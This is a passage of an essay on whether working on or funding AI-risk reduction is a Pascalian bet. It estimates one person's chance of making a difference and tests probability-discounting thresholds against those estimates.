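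The penalty does not fully solve Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky added a second penalty, for complicated hypotheses, because otherwise an endless series of claims about ever-larger numbers could each add the same amount to the expected value, and the sum would have no limit. He still called the problem wide open. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post that favours extreme confidence that muggers are lying or mistaken, accepts that a prior against large effects does not remove recklessness entirely. Even when probabilities fall with the size of the claim, expected value can still favour some long shots, and evidence can make a penalised hypothesis probable again. A prior should also describe the world, so wanting to avoid an awkward decision is a poor reason for choosing one, and Hanson's counting argument is valuable because it supports the penalty for a reason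 unrelated to muggers.

### Conditioning more than once

Someone who uses a defensible ratio can still end up planning for a very unlikely world. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that people who decide to act as if one convenient but improbable thing were true rarely stop there. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Each assumption makes the world they are planning for less likely, and they usually don't keep count. He wrote that if there were a good expected-value argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once. He thought the worlds that survive would mostly be ones where people kept facing their real situation, and so were ready to use unexpected luck.

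Suppose a researcher considers five assumptions: that AI comes soon, that it uses today's methods, that one particular company builds it, that governments don't intervene, and that a favourite safety technique can work. Each has a probability of 25% and a leverage ratio of 3.5. Taken alone, each assumption gets 54% of the weight, which seems to justify planning for it. If the assumptions are independent and the leverage multiplies, the world where all five hold has a probability of about one in 1,000 and a leverage of 525. Its share of the weight is 0.54⁵, or about 4.5%. A researcher who adopts all five assumptions because each seems justified alone is therefore planning for a world that gets little of the weight, even when every multiplier is counted in full.

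*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, defends planning around the card that could still win the game, as in Delaney's comparison, but its card player knows that most possible draws lose. The reply tells readers not to assume comfortable improbabilities and acknowledges that its own approach carries that risk. Unlike AI researchers, the card player can work out a definite probability for each draw from the number of cards left in the deck.

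A researcher can keep a similar count by listing every assumption a plan depends on and multiplying the probabilities. In the example, a plan that needs only the first assumption works in worlds with 54% of the weight. To match it, the plan that needs all five would have to be about twelve times as effective in the worlds where it works.

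## Estimating the chance that one person's work makes the difference

Even a reliable leverage ratio only compares one timeline with another. It doesn't show whether one more career is likely enough to matter on either, so answering someone who doubts this requires an estimate of the probability that one person's work makes the difference.

### Why a high risk does not settle the matter

People who defend work on AI risk against the charge of Pascalian reasoning usually point to how probable the risk is. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in AI safety give figures like 10%, 20% or 50% for human extinction within a decade, and treats these as ordinary probabilities. If a library gives out free ice cream one day a week and a visitor has forgotten which day, the chance of getting some is one in seven, and nobody would call the trip Pascalian. The essay's writer would guess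 a lower figure for AI risk, about 1%, which is roughly the share of people with red hair. An older forum comment makes the same defence: *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*.

The definition is right, but it leaves open which probability has to be low. Thornley argued in April 2026 that it is the difference-making probability, and that people on both sides had got this wrong. In his example of God's coin, a stranger has a one-in-a-bajillion chance of being honest, where a bajillion is some absurdly large number, and ten bajillion people will go to heaven or hell depending on how the coin lands. Half the time the coin would have landed heads anyway, so handing over the wallet saves five people from hell in expectation. An expected-value maximiser who cares enough about those five people hands it over, although the stranger is almost certainly lying. One reader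 found the example so strange that they might just hand over the wallet, but granted that it would still be a mugging if God were replaced by an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

Let *r* be the probability of catastrophe without your work, and *a* the probability that your work averts the catastrophe, given that it would otherwise happen. The probability that your work makes the difference is then *r* × *a*. Raising *r* from 10% to 50% multiplies this product by five, but *a* can vary far more, from a few percent for a head of government to almost nothing for a random stranger. A high *r* does rule out one kind of Pascalian argument, in which your chance of making a difference is tiny because the catastrophe itself is so unlikely. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-sextillion chance of happening, nobody's chance of making the difference can be higher than that.

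The usual defence works better for governments than for individuals. As one reader told Thornley, people who cite a high risk are often arguing about what a society should do, and they assume that strong action would greatly reduce the danger. If the risk is 20% and a government could halve it, the government has a 10% chance of making the difference. Thornley agreed that this assumption can safely go unstated when the question is whether the world, or the US government, can avert a catastrophe, but he thought it far too doubtful to leave unstated for someone wondering whether to take a job in AI safety.

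### Small shares in a large effort

Individuals can reply that their small chances add up. If 10,000 people each cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, together they cut it by ten percentage points. Advising each of them not to bother because one in 100,000 is too small to act on is in effect advising all of them to give up the ten points. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes a similar case in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. It sympathises with people who fear they will work on AI and achieve nothing, but thinks the world does better if some take that risk so that together they have the best chance of success.

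This reply doesn't help the stranger in the alley. However many people give him their wallets, he is just as likely to be lying, because all their hopes rest on the same improbable claim. Work on AI risk is somewhere between these cases. Researchers try different techniques and campaigners back different laws, so some can succeed where others fail, but they all depend on people being able to steer AI at all. If there is a 50% chance that people can't, an expected 10-point cut in risk is an even chance of a 20-point cut or none. Shared doubts of that size make the collective effort an ordinary gamble rather than a Pascalian one.

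Yudkowsky says he does not multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts, but he applies this rule to whole projects, not to each unit of effort. He would call it Pascalian to assign a tiny probability to an entire route to a good outcome and then use the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether the next unit of effort should go there. He does not consider it Pascalian to contribute to a large effort with a serious chance of success. Each added dollar raises that chance only very slightly, but this is true of any large effort that either succeeds or fails. If a project as a whole has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he expects something else to have a larger chance and equal stakes.

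His distinction explains why a small marginal effect is not by itself a sign of bad reasoning. Someone deciding about their own career may still object that they control only their own contribution. The chance that this contribution makes the difference is worth calculating, because it matters to anyone who would ignore probabilities below some threshold.

### The average person's share

Thornley thinks the individual's chance is "high, or at least high enough", because his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He gives no figure beyond saying that it is far above one in a bajillion, which is a very low bar. If each of four people in a chain has a one-in-ten chance of persuading the next, and the leader at the end has a one-in-100 chance of deciding the outcome, the first person's chance of making the difference is one in a million.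 But many people could trace such a chain, and nobody has measured how often the message gets through.

A different method takes what the whole field achieves and divides it by the number of people in it. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| | AI comes soon | AI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AI risk | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Cut in risk from all their work | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
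| Average cut per person | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of this timeline | 20% | 80% |
| Average after multiplying by that probability | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

An average person who prepares for early AI has a two-in-a-million chance of making the difference, and so does one who prepares for late AI. The leverage ratio in this example is 4, which is exactly the ratio at which a world with a 20% probability gets half the weight. Someone whose work would be just as useful on either timeline can add the two chances to get four in a million, because only one of the timelines will happen.

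The tie depends on assuming that a field four times as large reduces risk by the same amount. If the reduction instead grows with field size raised to the power of 0.3, Cook and Corlouer's exponent, and 5,000 people reduce risk by five percentage points, then 20,000 people would reduce it by about 7.6. The average person preparing for late AI would then have about a three in a million chance of making the difference.

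The same method works for money. Suppose the field spends $3 billion before transformative AI arrives, and that this spending again lowers risk by five percentage points if AI comes soon. A gift of $1,000 is one three-millionth of the spending, so its average share of the reduction is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by the 20% chance of short timelines gives about 3 × 10⁻⁹, or three in a billion.

These inputs are reasonably consistent, since $3 billion divided among 5,000 people is $600,000 each, or $200,000 a year for three years. A donor who covered the whole cost of one average researcher would have the same two-in-a-million chance of making the difference as the researcher. Both could be right that the work would not have happened without them, but adding their chances would count the work twice.

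### Current field sizes and budgets

The published headcounts are lower than 5,000. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the rest worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. Readers pointed out that the estimate counts people at AI safety organisations, so it leaves out many academics who do the same work under another name. It also includes people at broader institutes whose work has little to do with transformative AI. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand". Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few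 hundred.

Nikola Jurkovic's 2023 forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures such small effects in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so the average person in the example above averts two. The next table shows how that figure changes with the size of the field and what it achieves, with the chance of short timelines still at 20%.

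| People in the field | Microdooms per person if together they cut risk by 0.1 points | By 1 point | By 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |

The uncertainty about headcount changes the answer by a factor of less than five, while the columns differ by a factor of 50. No observation shows which column is right. The field cannot remove more risk than there is, so the total risk sets a limit. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects the field to cut it by five points is assuming that a few thousand people remove a quarter of it. If the risk is only 1%, removing a quarter of it cuts the probability by 0.25 points, and the average among 5,000 people is 0.1 microdooms. A lower chance that AI comes soon also reduces the estimates, and at the careful sceptic's 1%, every figure in the table would be 20 times smaller.

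Budgets have grown faster than headcounts. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. The estimates for eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice and exclude what companies and governments spend on their own safety work.

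If funders keep spending at the 2026 rate for three years, the total is $5.4 billion, and the chance that a $1,000 gift makes the difference is about two in a billion instead of three. If their spending doubles each year, the total is $12.6 billion and the chance falls to 0.8 in a billion. Further growth is likely. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation are expected to be the main vehicles for a wave of new giving. But a gift's timing matters as well as its share of the total. Coefficient Giving thinks that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

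These probabilities are tiny but far larger than those in arguments that rely on astronomical stakes. Bostrom calculated that, given even a 1% chance of an enormous future population, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. If $1,000 buys a reduction of two in a billion, a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ would cost about five billionths of a dollar.

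The case for giving does not need a large future population either. Jurkovic points out that one microdoom corresponds to about 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. If the $5.4 billion figure is right and the catastrophe would kill everyone, a $1,000 gift saves about 15 of them in expectation. He gives $5,000 as the rough cost of saving a life through GiveWell's recommended charities, which makes the gift look about 74 times as effective. One reader replied with Karnofsky's warning against taking such estimates literally, and a calculation that starts from a guess about the whole field could easily be off by a factor of 74. Still, the comparison is between a small chance of saving the eight billion people now alive and a surer way of saving a few.

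### From the average to the next person

The average measures what people already in the field achieve, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know the marginal effect of adding one more person. Jurkovic's post shows how different the two can be. It was written when the field was much smaller. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated that about 400 people worked directly on the problem, and Jurkovic assumed 350. Jurkovic called his models extremely naive, and they assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

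His main model has diminishing returns. An ideal workforce of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and the cut grows with the logarithm of the number of people. If *R* is the full cut, *M* the ideal size and *N* the present size, then

total cut = *R* × ln *N* / ln *M*

effect of one more person ≈ *R* / (*N* × ln *M*)

With 350 people, one more reduces the risk by 0.2 / (350 × 11.5), or about 50 microdooms, which agrees with the 49 that Jurkovic reports. The same curve implies that the first 350 people had already cut the risk by about ten percentage points, an average of 290 microdooms each, so the next person contributes only about a sixth as much.

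Another of Jurkovic's models assumes that 350 people together cut the risk by ten percentage points, and that a tenth of them produce 90% of the impact. The mean is 286 microdooms averted per person, but the median is 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts only 269. Newcomers who don't know where they would fall in this distribution should use the mean of what newcomers add. Those with good evidence that they would be ordinary researchers should expect much less. His third model assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk linearly by ten percentage points, so each additional person would avert about ten microdooms.

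The field is now larger than these results assume. The formula for diminishing returns gives 16 microdooms for the next person in a field of 1,100 people and about 3.5 in a field of 5,000. Both figures assume that a field of the ideal size would achieve the full 20-point cut, and both cover existential risk across all timelines combined.

In the earlier example, 5,000 people cut risk by five percentage points if AI comes soon. That timeline has a 20% chance, so the average person averts two microdooms in expectation. If the cut follows Jurkovic's logarithmic curve, the next person averts about 0.2 microdooms. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent, the next person averts 30% of the average, or 0.6 microdooms. Both marginal estimates are below one in a million, although the average is above it.

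Even the marginal figure may overstate one person's effect. Hiring someone adds a full person to the field only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty. If the next-best applicant would have done 80% as well and would otherwise have worked on something unrelated, the person hired adds only a fifth of the job's effect, and 0.6 microdooms becomes 0.12. If the rejected applicant finds another job in AI safety, the estimate falls by less. A reader of Jurkovic's post also noted that somebody else may produce the same research a little later, and that most papers have little lasting influence. If timelines are short, a delay of a year or two could matter a great deal, so early work may keep more of its value.

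Some people can expect to have much more effect than average. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that most of that money would otherwise go unspent for another year. That is 1% of the total in a field spending $3 billion. At the average rate, it comes to 100 microdooms, or 50 times the average person's share.

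That figure is too high for the grantmaker alone. The donor and the people who do the work are also necessary, and money that goes unspent for a year can still be spent later. If the delay would reduce its value by a fifth, the grantmaker accounts for at most 20 microdooms. One reader doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was holding the money back, since he could name five organisations that could usefully absorb another $10 million. A member of the hiring team replied that some groups wanted other funders, some could spend more only on projects below Coefficient Giving's standard, and others were waiting to be assessed. So an additional dollar may do less good than the average dollar, but a shortage of staff can still make one hire unusually valuable.

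### Work that does harm

People who work on AI risk can also increase it. A safety technique might make a dangerous model easier to sell, and a clumsy campaign might turn a government against regulation. One of Thornley's readers observed that most people in the field seem to think some respected projects make catastrophe more likely, but they disagree about which ones. In the discussion of grantmakers, a critic said that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. Thornley agreed that anyone considering the field should count the probability of causing a catastrophe as well as the probability of preventing one.

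The five-point cut in the example is a net figure, so the field's work could also be causing substantial harm. Suppose that if AI comes soon, the field's useful work removes 15 points of risk and its mistakes add ten. With 5,000 people and a 20% chance of short timelines, the average person averts six microdooms and causes four, for the same net reduction of two. If the mistakes added 16 points instead, the average person would cause slightly more risk than they averted. Those small harms would also add up, so recruiting thousands more people like them would raise the overall risk.

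The split between useful and harmful work also affects what a person should do after joining. In the example, someone who was otherwise average but avoided half the usual mistakes would avert six microdooms and cause two. They would avert a net four microdooms, twice the average, without doing more useful work.

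## Applying a probability threshold

Someone can accept that a career in AI safety has a two-in-a-million chance of making the difference and still think that nobody should base a decision on such small odds. Probability discounting, also called Nicolausian discounting, turns this reaction into a rule by treating every probability below some threshold as zero when deciding, however much is at stake. A person who follows this rule would refuse Bostrom's mugger whatever he promised, because the 10⁻¹⁶ chance that he is honest falls below every threshold discussed here. Whether they would also reject work on short timelines depends on where they set the threshold and which probability they compare with it.

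### Proposed thresholds and the reasons for them

According to *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022), Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the rule in a 1714 letter. He was trying to solve the puzzle of the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected value is infinite, although three games in four pay no more than $4. A player who ignores every length with a probability below one in a million has only 19 lengths left, and would pay about $19.

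Bernoulli saw that the rule needed a number but did not supply one. The French naturalist Buffon supplied one in a 1777 work, which *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates into English. Buffon's mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day. A healthy man of that age has no fear of dying within 24 hours, so Buffon concluded that people should treat any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. He applied this to hopes as well as fears. If a man bought one ticket every day in a lottery with a single prize and 10,000 blanks, Buffon would bet him at even odds that the man would die before winning.

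Daniel Bernoulli, another mathematician in the family, replied in 1762 that the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. The man without fear must therefore face a smaller risk, and Bernoulli thought this implied a threshold of about 1 in 100,000. Condorcet later settled on 1 in 144,768. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) explains that this is the difference between a 47-year-old man's risk of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which Condorcet thought would worry nobody.

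These arguments start from what people do ignore, which may differ from what they should ignore. Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed with Buffon that people ignore such small chances of death, but attributed this to thoughtlessness. He asked whether anyone would feel easy if their name were on one of 10,000 tickets in a public lottery about to pick a victim.

Modern defenders mostly avoid claiming that one threshold is right for everybody. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes. Kosonen reports that Monton considers the threshold subjective within reason and sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that will not happen. (The probability of 50 tails in a row is 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, so his figure lies between the probabilities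 of 50 and 51 tails.) The philosopher Nicholas Smith makes the weaker claim that rationality permits people to ignore small probabilities but does not require it.

Gregory Lewis chose one in a million for a different purpose. In *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, he argues that nobody should call a decision Pascalian when the probability is at or above that level, but he does not tell people to ignore everything below it. A chance of 10⁻¹⁰ seems "reasonably pascalian" to him, and he does not settle whether probabilities between the two are Pascalian.

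His first example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the risk of a failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the risk of a fatal crash from engine failure is below one in a million. Airlines nevertheless fly aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. People admire pilots who do this and don't think they are falling for a Pascal's mugging. The chance of casting the decisive vote in an election with *n* voters is between 1/*n* and 10/*n*, depending on how close the race is, so it drops below one in a million when there are more than ten million voters. An asteroid large enough to devastate the planet has a chance of between one in a million and one in ten million of hitting in a given century, and most people are glad that astronomers keep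 watch.

The aviation example is weaker than it looks as support for acting on a single remote chance. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million risk per flight means several crashes a year, and precautions against those are easy to justify. Asteroids are a better comparison for AI risk, because the small probability is of a single event that would affect everybody.

### Four ways of ignoring a small probability

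Applying a threshold requires deciding which probabilities to compare with it. Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, which lead to different conclusions about the same career. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and a researcher who uses Buffon's threshold would lower that chance by two in a million over their career. The researcher's alternative is an ordinary job that is certain to do a small amount of good.

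The simplest method, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, is to ignore unlikely outcomes. The researcher lists the possible outcomes of each option, drops any less probable than 1 in 10,000, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 100%, and calculates expected value as usual. This removes the mugger's reward but doesn't change the career's expected value. The career's two outcomes are catastrophe, at about 10%, and no catastrophe, at about 90%. Both are far above the threshold, so shifting two in a million of probability from one to the other still counts in full.

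State discounting removes unlikely states of the world instead. In the version that suits the objection best, the researcher compares each option with doing nothing and sorts the possibilities into three states:

- a catastrophe happens whatever the researcher does (just under 10%)
- a catastrophe happens unless the researcher takes the safety job (two in a million)
- no catastrophe happens either way (90%)

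The researcher then ignores the state with a probability of two in a million. In the other two states the safety job achieves nothing, so the ordinary job is the better choice.

In tail discounting, the researcher orders all the outcomes from worst to best, cuts a slice with a probability of 1 in 10,000 off each end, and calculates with the rest. This removes the mugger's reward, which is at the top end. A catastrophe with a 10% probability is much too likely to fit in the bottom slice, so the career keeps nearly all its value. Kosonen adds that even very improbable human extinction would stay in the calculation, as long as there were decent chances of both better and worse futures. She thinks there are, since a future with enough human and animal suffering could be worse than extinction.

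The last method ignores unlikely differences between options. For each state, the researcher calculates how much better or worse an option is than doing nothing, orders these differences from the largest loss to the largest gain, and discards both ends. The career produces a large gain in only two cases in a million, and discarding the top end removes all of them, so the career again has no value.

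| What the person ignores | The mugger's reward | One career in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely outcomes | Removed | Kept |
| Unlikely states | Removed | Removed |
| The best and worst tails | Removed | Kept |
| Unlikely differences from doing nothing | Removed | Removed |

A critic who uses a probability threshold to dismiss careers in AI safety has to apply it to the probability of making a difference, which Thornley emphasised. Someone who applies it to the probabilities of outcomes instead can reject every Pascal's mugger and still choose a career in AI safety.

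### Which AI work falls below each threshold

The next table applies the thresholds to figures from the earlier estimates. The 1% is the chance that the whole field averts a catastrophe in short timelines. It is a 20% chance that AI comes soon, multiplied by a five-percentage-point cut in risk if it does. The figures for the career and the gift treat each as an average share of the field's effort. Lewis's row shows what would happen if someone used his figure as a cut-off.

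| Threshold | AI comes soon (20%) | Whole field averts a catastrophe in short timelines (1%) | One career (2 × 10⁻⁶) | A $1,000 gift (3 × 10⁻⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Daniel Bernoulli, 1 in 100,000 | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Lewis, 1 in 1,000,000 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
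| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

None of the thresholds excludes the possibility that AI comes soon, even at the careful sceptic's probability of 1%. Probability discounting therefore does not support the objection that short timelines are too improbable to plan for. It is relevant only to the objection that one person is too unlikely to make a difference.

Whether that complaint holds depends on details nobody knows. The probability for an average career is twice Lewis's threshold, but the estimates for one person in the field ranged from 0.04 to about nine in a million. The next person hired, at perhaps 0.6 in a million, would fall below Lewis's threshold. A grantmaker with a 20-in-a-million chance would pass every threshold except Buffon's. Monton's threshold excludes almost nothing, and even a gift of a tenth of a cent would pass it.

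A person who ignores probabilities below a threshold also can't compare options that fall below it. With Buffon's figure, the grantmaker's chance and the chance of someone who averts 0.04 microdooms both count as zero, although one is 500 times the other. Some versions of the rule use the ignored possibilities to break ties, but even then a slightly shorter commute would decide between the jobs.

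### Whether a threshold can favour long timelines

A threshold would matter most for the leverage argument if it ruled out work on short timelines but allowed work on long ones. Let *p* be the probability that AI comes soon, and let *q*ₛ and *q*ₗ be one person's chances of making the difference if AI comes soon and if it comes later. A threshold *t* has this effect only if

*p* × *q*ₛ < *t* ≤ (1 − *p*) × *q*ₗ

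In the earlier example, the average person's chance was two in a million on either timeline, so no threshold could separate the two timelines. When the field's achievements grew with its size, the chance for later work rose to about three in a million. To separate them, a threshold would then have to lie between two and three in a million, and none of the proposals above does.

The gap is wider for people who think early arrival is unlikely. The chance of making the difference through later work, divided by the chance through early work, equals (1 − *p*) / *p* divided by the leverage ratio, where *p* is the probability of short timelines. At a leverage ratio of 3, the result is 1.3 if *p* is 20%, 6.3 if it is 5%, and 33 if it is 1%. In the earlier example, where the leverage ratio was 4, someone who gives short timelines a 1% probability would have a one-in-ten-million chance of making the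 difference through early work and about a 2.5-in-a-million chance through later work. A cut-off at one in a million would exclude the early work and keep the later work.

But this person did not need a threshold. If success is worth the same on both timelines, a threshold can exclude early work alone only if later work already has the higher expected value. The threshold can stop the person from hedging, but it does not change which timeline comes first. If short timelines have a 20% probability and a leverage ratio of 9, early work is 2.25 times as likely as later work to make the difference, and a threshold between those two chances would exclude work on long timelines instead. Someone who sets the threshold after seeing the estimates can exclude whichever work is less likely to make the difference, so a critic of short timelines should choose the threshold beforehand and apply it to long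 timelines too.

### How the answer changes with the slicing

Probabilities also depend on how finely people divide up the possibilities. Ord's 10% chance of transformative AI within three years works out to less than one in 10,000 per day. A person who checked each day separately against Buffon's threshold would ignore every day's chance and conclude that transformative AI is certain not to arrive in those three years. Kosonen makes the same point about extinction between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055. Nobody should ignore a large risk because each hour's share of it is small, but it is hard to say which division is right.

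The estimate for a career can be divided just as easily. Its two-in-a-million chance is above Lewis's figure, but spread over the 36 months in which AI might come soon, it falls below that figure, to about six in 100 million per month. Dividing by person has a similar effect. The field's 1% is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, but the share of each of its 5,000 members is one-fiftieth of the threshold.

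Dividing the probability by date counts against long timelines more than short ones, because long timelines cover more dates. If the average person's chance from later work is also two in a million, and AI's arrival is spread over 40 years, the chance for each month is about four in a billion. With a cut-off of one in 100 million per month, early work would pass and later work would fail. The only reason is that the later period has more months, which doesn't affect which work is worth doing.

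Lewis acknowledges this problem. He estimates very roughly that crossing a road once without looking carries an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who crossed one road a day this way for 50 years would face a risk of about 14%. The chance that any single glance prevents an injury might seem too small to matter, but nobody would advise a child to stop looking. Lewis suggests that a probability should count if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of slicing it. AI safety careers easily pass that test when considered as part of a field, but so would nearly anything that enough people do, so the test depends mostly on which ways of slicing count as reasonable.

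Barrington shows that the difficulty arises even without perverse descriptions. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. They ignore probabilities below 0.3%. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 people in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people and the other with 101, and each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit. Boris must not fire because 0.4% is above the threshold, but Doris may because each of her bad outcomes is below it, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. Each commander has described the situation correctly. If the missile could hit enough different buildings, Doris could ignore a total risk of any size. Barrington argues that letting the threshold vary with how finely the situation is described does not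 escape the problem.

AI risk has the same structure. A catastrophe could come from any of several companies, in any month, through any of many failures, and no two of these possible catastrophes would be exactly as bad as each other. A person who treats each one as a separate outcome could ignore a total risk of 10% or more.

### Attempts to repair the rule

One natural repair is to treat possibilities as the same whenever they are equally good. Kosonen gives an example of how this can go wrong for a state discounter. In the example, humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and two space programmes with the same small cost might extend that. Their results depend on which of four events happens.

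| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is plainly the better choice because it does better in event B and equally well in the others. If the threshold is just above 2%, however, the discounter ignores Programme 1's 2% chance of five billion years, leaving an expected 1.03 billion years before the cost. The discounter also ignores Programme 2's 1% chance of five billion years, but its chance of two billion years is 4% rather than 3%, which raises the expected figure to 1.04 billion. The discounter therefore chooses the worse programme, having ignored the large gain that event B brings under Programme 1 while counting the modest gain it brings under Programme 2.

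Comparing the options directly with each other leads to a different fault, circular preferences. In another of her examples, a donor thinks an AI catastrophe has a 5% probability and ignores differences smaller than two percentage points. A pure AI safety project would lower the risk to 3%. A mixed project would lower it to 4% and save one life. A malaria charity would save two lives and leave the risk as it is. The donor prefers pure safety to the charity, because a two-point reduction counts. The donor prefers the charity to the mixed project, because a one-point reduction does not count and the charity saves more lives. But the donor also prefers the mixed project to pure safety, because their risks differ by only one point and the mixed project saves a life. Someone could therefore charge the donor a small fee for each exchange and bring them back to the option they started with.

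Tail discounting avoids the problem of slicing by date, since dividing an outcome into finer pieces doesn't change its place in the order. But in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says one big problem with it is that a person who follows it will sometimes pay for something they could have kept for free. Philosophers call a series of trades that exploits someone this way a money pump. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) traces this vulnerability to a violation of Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, a given chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second.

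An example with timelines shows how the money pump works on someone who ignores unlikely differences. A researcher uses a threshold of one in 200,000 and holds a post that matters only if AI comes soon. If it does, the post gives a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Since AI has only a 20% chance of coming soon, the chance today is two in a million, which is below the threshold. The researcher therefore ignores it and pays a small fee to swap the post for one that would do a little reliable good if AI comes soon. Then the researcher learns that AI is coming soon. The old post's chance is now one in 100,000, which is above the threshold, so the researcher pays again to get it back. They could have resolved in advance never to switch back, but they would then have to keep to that decision even when the chance was above their own threshold. Kosonen discusses several ways of avoiding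 exploitation and concludes that this money pump makes discounting less plausible.

In a raffle with ten million tickets and a different prize for each, every outcome has a probability below one in a million, and ignoring them all would be absurd. Anyone who ignores small probabilities therefore needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, either recommends gambles as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences. If Cibinel is right, a threshold cannot be the principle that distinguishes Pascal's muggings from good long shots, although using one could still be a useful habit.

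Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for the habit of ignoring tiny probabilities. Evidence often cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻¹⁵ or zero, and in such cases people sometimes have good reason to round down. A fixed threshold is still arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and can lead people to ignore important outcomes. But the habit is useful in practice. A reader of Kosonen's interview said that if they hadn't learned it as a child, they would have tried hard not to move, for fear of accidentally breaking an atom and setting off a nuclear explosion.

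On this approach, the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the probability. An estimate of one crash per million flights rests on records of millions of flights. No comparable record supports the estimate of two in a million for a career, but that estimate is small mainly because it divides a 1% effect among 5,000 people. If the evidence supports the 1% figure, dividing it does not make it less reliable. If the evidence is too coarse to distinguish a net effect of 1% from none, people should doubt the field's effort as a whole, whatever each member's share.

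### Kosonen's defence of concern for the far future

Kosonen asks whether probability discounting undermines longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes. She considers three ways it might, and argues that all of them fail.

According to the argument from low risks, people should ignore existential catastrophes because they are so improbable. She replies that the estimated probabilities are too high to ignore. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI whose goals conflict with human ones at one in ten. Even a very conservative estimate for AI would be one in 1,000, which is ten times Buffon's threshold.

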